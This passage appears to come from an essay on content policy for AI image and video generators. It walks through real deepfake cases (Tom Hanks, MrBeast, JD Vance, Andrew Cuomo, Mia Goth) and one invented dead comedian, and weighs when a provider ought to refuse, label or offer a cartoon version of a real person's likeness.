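In October 2023, Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a video "promoting some dental plan with an AI version of me." He added, "I have nothing to do with it," CBS News' *Tom Hanks* reported. He did not name the company behind the advertisement, according to Government Technology's *Does Tom Hanks want you to have good dental hygiene?*

Hanks was clearly identifiable, actors often advertise things like dental plans, and there was no joke. A provider should refuse to generate a picture like this, and marking it "AI-generated" would not be enough. That May, Hanks had said on a podcast that AI could let an actor keep starring in films as a 32-year-old forever. A viewer who remembered the remark might take the mark to mean that Hanks had licensed a digital double.

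An agreement signed by Hanks would reverse the decision, but a provider could check for one only if the request mentioned the dental plan. If the fraudster asked only for Hanks talking to a camera and added the sales pitch later, the provider would know no more than the provider that drew Swift in a costume. The platform would then have to catch the advertisement.

The same week, a scam advertisement on TikTok used a fake video of the YouTube star Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast. Fortune (2023) suggested that Donaldson's record of extravagant charity may have made the video believable. An offer that would look absurd coming from Hanks can be believable from MrBeast, so a reviewer has to judge plausibility for each person. TikTok said it had removed the advertisement and the account within hours.

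Fraudsters have continued to use the method. In 2026, Hart reported in *Taylor Swift deepfakes are pushing scams on TikTok* that fakes of Swift and Rihanna were promoting dubious services on TikTok to collect personal data.

### JD Vance and the couch

On October 1, 2025, Gavin Newsom posted an AI video of Vice President JD Vance in cartoonish clothes, discussing the government shutdown in a squeaky voice. In another video that week, a fake Vance hosted a program called "A History of Couches" and praised the Chesterfield. The caption, quoted in TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Joins Trump AI Meme War With Videos About JD Vance*, said that tariffs had made Vance's "sweet beloved couch" more expensive. Trump had just posted AI videos mocking two Democratic leaders in Congress.

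A provider should generate both videos. Vance is identifiable, but the distortion is in his face, clothes and voice, so it would remain in a repost. Without the caption, the couch video would lose its point about tariffs, but it would still show a vice president lecturing on upholstery. Neither video suggests that Vance supports a product or a candidate. The provider could have seen all of this in the request and the result. It might not have known that the user worked for a governor, but the user's job shouldn't affect the decision.

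A natural face and voice would reverse the decision. In *Gavin Newsom Loves AI Satire Now!*, Soave (2025) accepts that the Vance video may be more obviously fake than the cloned voice of Kamala Harris that Newsom wanted to outlaw, but gives this difference little weight, arguing that speech mocking politicians needs the widest possible latitude. That is a strong argument against a law. But a provider isn't punishing anyone, and it mainly has to find out whether viewers can tell that Vance never said the words.

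Newsom's press office made a video that is harder to judge, a fake television interview in which Vance defends a love of couches. According to the Daily Beast, the video drew on a viral but baseless claim that Vance's memoir describes sex with a couch. It also mocked Vance over real photographs of him at Yale in a dress and a wig. Some reviewers would allow the video because the couch joke was already famous. Others would object that people trust interviews, and that mixing real photographs with a false claim makes the claim more believable. If Vance's face is undistorted, the drawn style seems the best choice because it would look less like real television and still ridicule him.

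### Andrew Cuomo at work

Cuomo's advertisement with the subway train and the skyscraper windows mixed real and artificial footage. Gizmodo's *Mamdani Ridicules Andrew Cuomo’s New AI-Generated Campaign Ad* describes an AI-made Cuomo who also stands on the stock exchange floor and holds open a Broadway curtain, while the real Cuomo talks to the camera about hiring police officers. Text at the bottom disclosed the use of AI. The joke was that Cuomo could pretend to do many jobs but knew how to run a government. Semafor's *Andrew Cuomo embraces AI-self in political ad* (2025) called it one of the first cases of a politician promoting an AI image of themselves, and said that filming Cuomo outside a skyscraper would probably have cost much more.

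The provider should generate these scenes with a visible mark. They attach Cuomo to a campaign, but the campaign is his own and can prove he consented. A provider that bans campaign use would refuse anyway, for reasons unrelated to deception. The provider could not have told from the words "Andrew Cuomo washing skyscraper windows" whether the request came from the campaign, an opponent or a fan. It would have needed a verified account or something like Sora's consent system.

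The decision would be reversed if the advertisement showed a different politician instead of Cuomo. OPB's *NYC mayoral candidates make final push ahead of Election Day* (2025) mentions two examples from Cuomo's own campaign: a fake Mamdani eating rice in an advertisement that the campaign pulled, and another trick-or-treating in a video marked "AI generated." Critics called the pulled advertisement, "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani," racist and Islamophobic. It was also a kind of false endorsement, because it invented criminals who supported him. A provider should not make realistic scenes like these for a rival's campaign without Mamdani's consent. The Halloween video could be acceptable as a drawing, but a drawing would not make an advertisement that relies on an ethnic stereotype acceptable.

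Candidates have an obvious reason to call such material satire. City & State's *Hochul said what???* (May 2026) reported that an AI video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor of New York, might have broken the state's disclosure law. The law exempts satire and parody, and Blakeman said that people "like satire," according to 404 Media. Whether or not a court would accept that defense, a provider should look for the joke in the picture itself and ignore the description that comes with it.

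The best objection to the Cuomo advertisement is its wider effect. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center, told CJR that the advertisement was "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways." She may be right, since people who often see AI pictures that politicians have approved could find unapproved ones more plausible. But her objection applies to a whole kind of advertising, and refusing to make a picture of one candidate who consented would do very little about the problem.

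### Mia Goth's T-shirt

In October 2026, days after news broke that the actress Mia Goth had filed for divorce from the actor Shia LaBeouf, an Instagram account called miagoth_ posted an AI-generated picture of her in a T-shirt reading "My Ex Is My Biggest Fan." The account described itself as a fan page but had a blue verification badge and about a million followers, according to The News International's *Mia Goth’s rep address viral 'my ex is my biggest fan' image* (2026). The post played Beyoncé's "Single Ladies," and magazines including *People* and *OK!* reported the picture as genuine, according to *Actress Mia Goth says it’s ‘incomprehensible’ that Instagram allowed an AI image* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of an article in The Verge.

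Goth's representative told The Verge that she uses no social media and that her team had filed several complaints asking Instagram to remove the account. *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (Bryant, 2026) also quotes her team accusing Instagram of putting the spread of forged pictures ahead of protecting a public figure's likeness. Unlike Swift and Hanks, Goth had no account of her own where she could deny the post.

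The question about endorsements is too narrow for this case. The shirt doesn't link Goth to a product, a candidate or a cause, but it does attribute a message to her. The question about viewers does cover the problem, because an actress in a slogan T-shirt is entirely believable and the slogan sounds like her own joke.

The provider should offer a drawing. A fan can tease LaBeouf in a cartoon, and a magazine would be unlikely to report a cartoon as a photograph of what Goth wore. If Goth consented, the provider could allow a photorealistic version. The provider could have read the name and the slogan, and it might have known about the divorce if its model could search recent news. Instagram could see the badge and the account name, which did much to make the picture convincing, but the provider could not.

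Some reviewers would allow the photorealistic picture with a mark, because the slogan is a mild joke and Goth is famous. Others would refuse even the drawing, because a divorce is a private matter and an actress doesn't hold power the way a vice president does. The drawing is a compromise, and probably the right one for a picture this mild. A slogan accusing LaBeouf of something would be different, because a drawing can convey an accusation just as well as a photograph.

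Requests that start with a real photograph can be easier to judge. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes accounts on X that slightly edit genuine pictures of celebrities, apparently to earn money from the attention. One account put the singer Miley Cyrus's face on a paparazzi photograph of the actress Lena Dunham and asked why Cyrus's body had changed so fast. A provider that receives the photograph with an instruction to swap the faces should refuse, because it can see that the result will look real and contain no joke.

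### A dead comedian and a bottle of ketchup

Suppose a user asks for a frame from a 1980s television commercial in which Gil Marrow, an invented comedian who died in 2012, holds a bottle of Heinz ketchup. The user wants the subtitle to read "The best thing I ever tasted" and says the image is for a spoof.

The generator should refuse the request as written. Old commercials with comedians are common, so the image could pass for a frame from an archived one. It would not include the user's explanation, and nothing in it is funny. The brand is real, so the endorsement is more believable and a company could misuse it.

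A different subtitle would reverse the decision. If Marrow sits in a coffin and the subtitle reads "I've been dead since 2012, and it still tastes great," the joke is about companies that use dead stars to sell things. Even a viewer who had never heard of Marrow would understand the joke, and if the subtitle ran across his chest, most crops would still include it. The provider should then generate the picture with a mark. With the estate's documented consent, the provider could also generate the original picture, but that picture would be close to a real advertisement.

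The provider could have known that Marrow was dead, that the brand was real and that the requested frame lacked a joke, but not whether the user worked for Heinz. Heinz would need the estate's permission in many states to run even the coffin version as a commercial. New York strengthened its protection for dead people in December 2025, as Savare and Sterba explain in *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI-generated performers in advertising*.

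Even the coffin version will divide reviewers. One might say that the dead no longer need fees or a reputation, and that estates would use a veto to protect income and dignity at the expense of comedy. Another might answer that Marrow can't disown a picture as Hanks could disown the dental plan once he learned of it, and that Marrow's children may find the coffin cruel. The second reviewer is right that the dead need more protection from believable endorsements, and that is a good reason to refuse the original frame. But the coffin version isn't a believable endorsement, and although a family's distress is real, forbidding pictures because of it would rule out most jokes about the dead.
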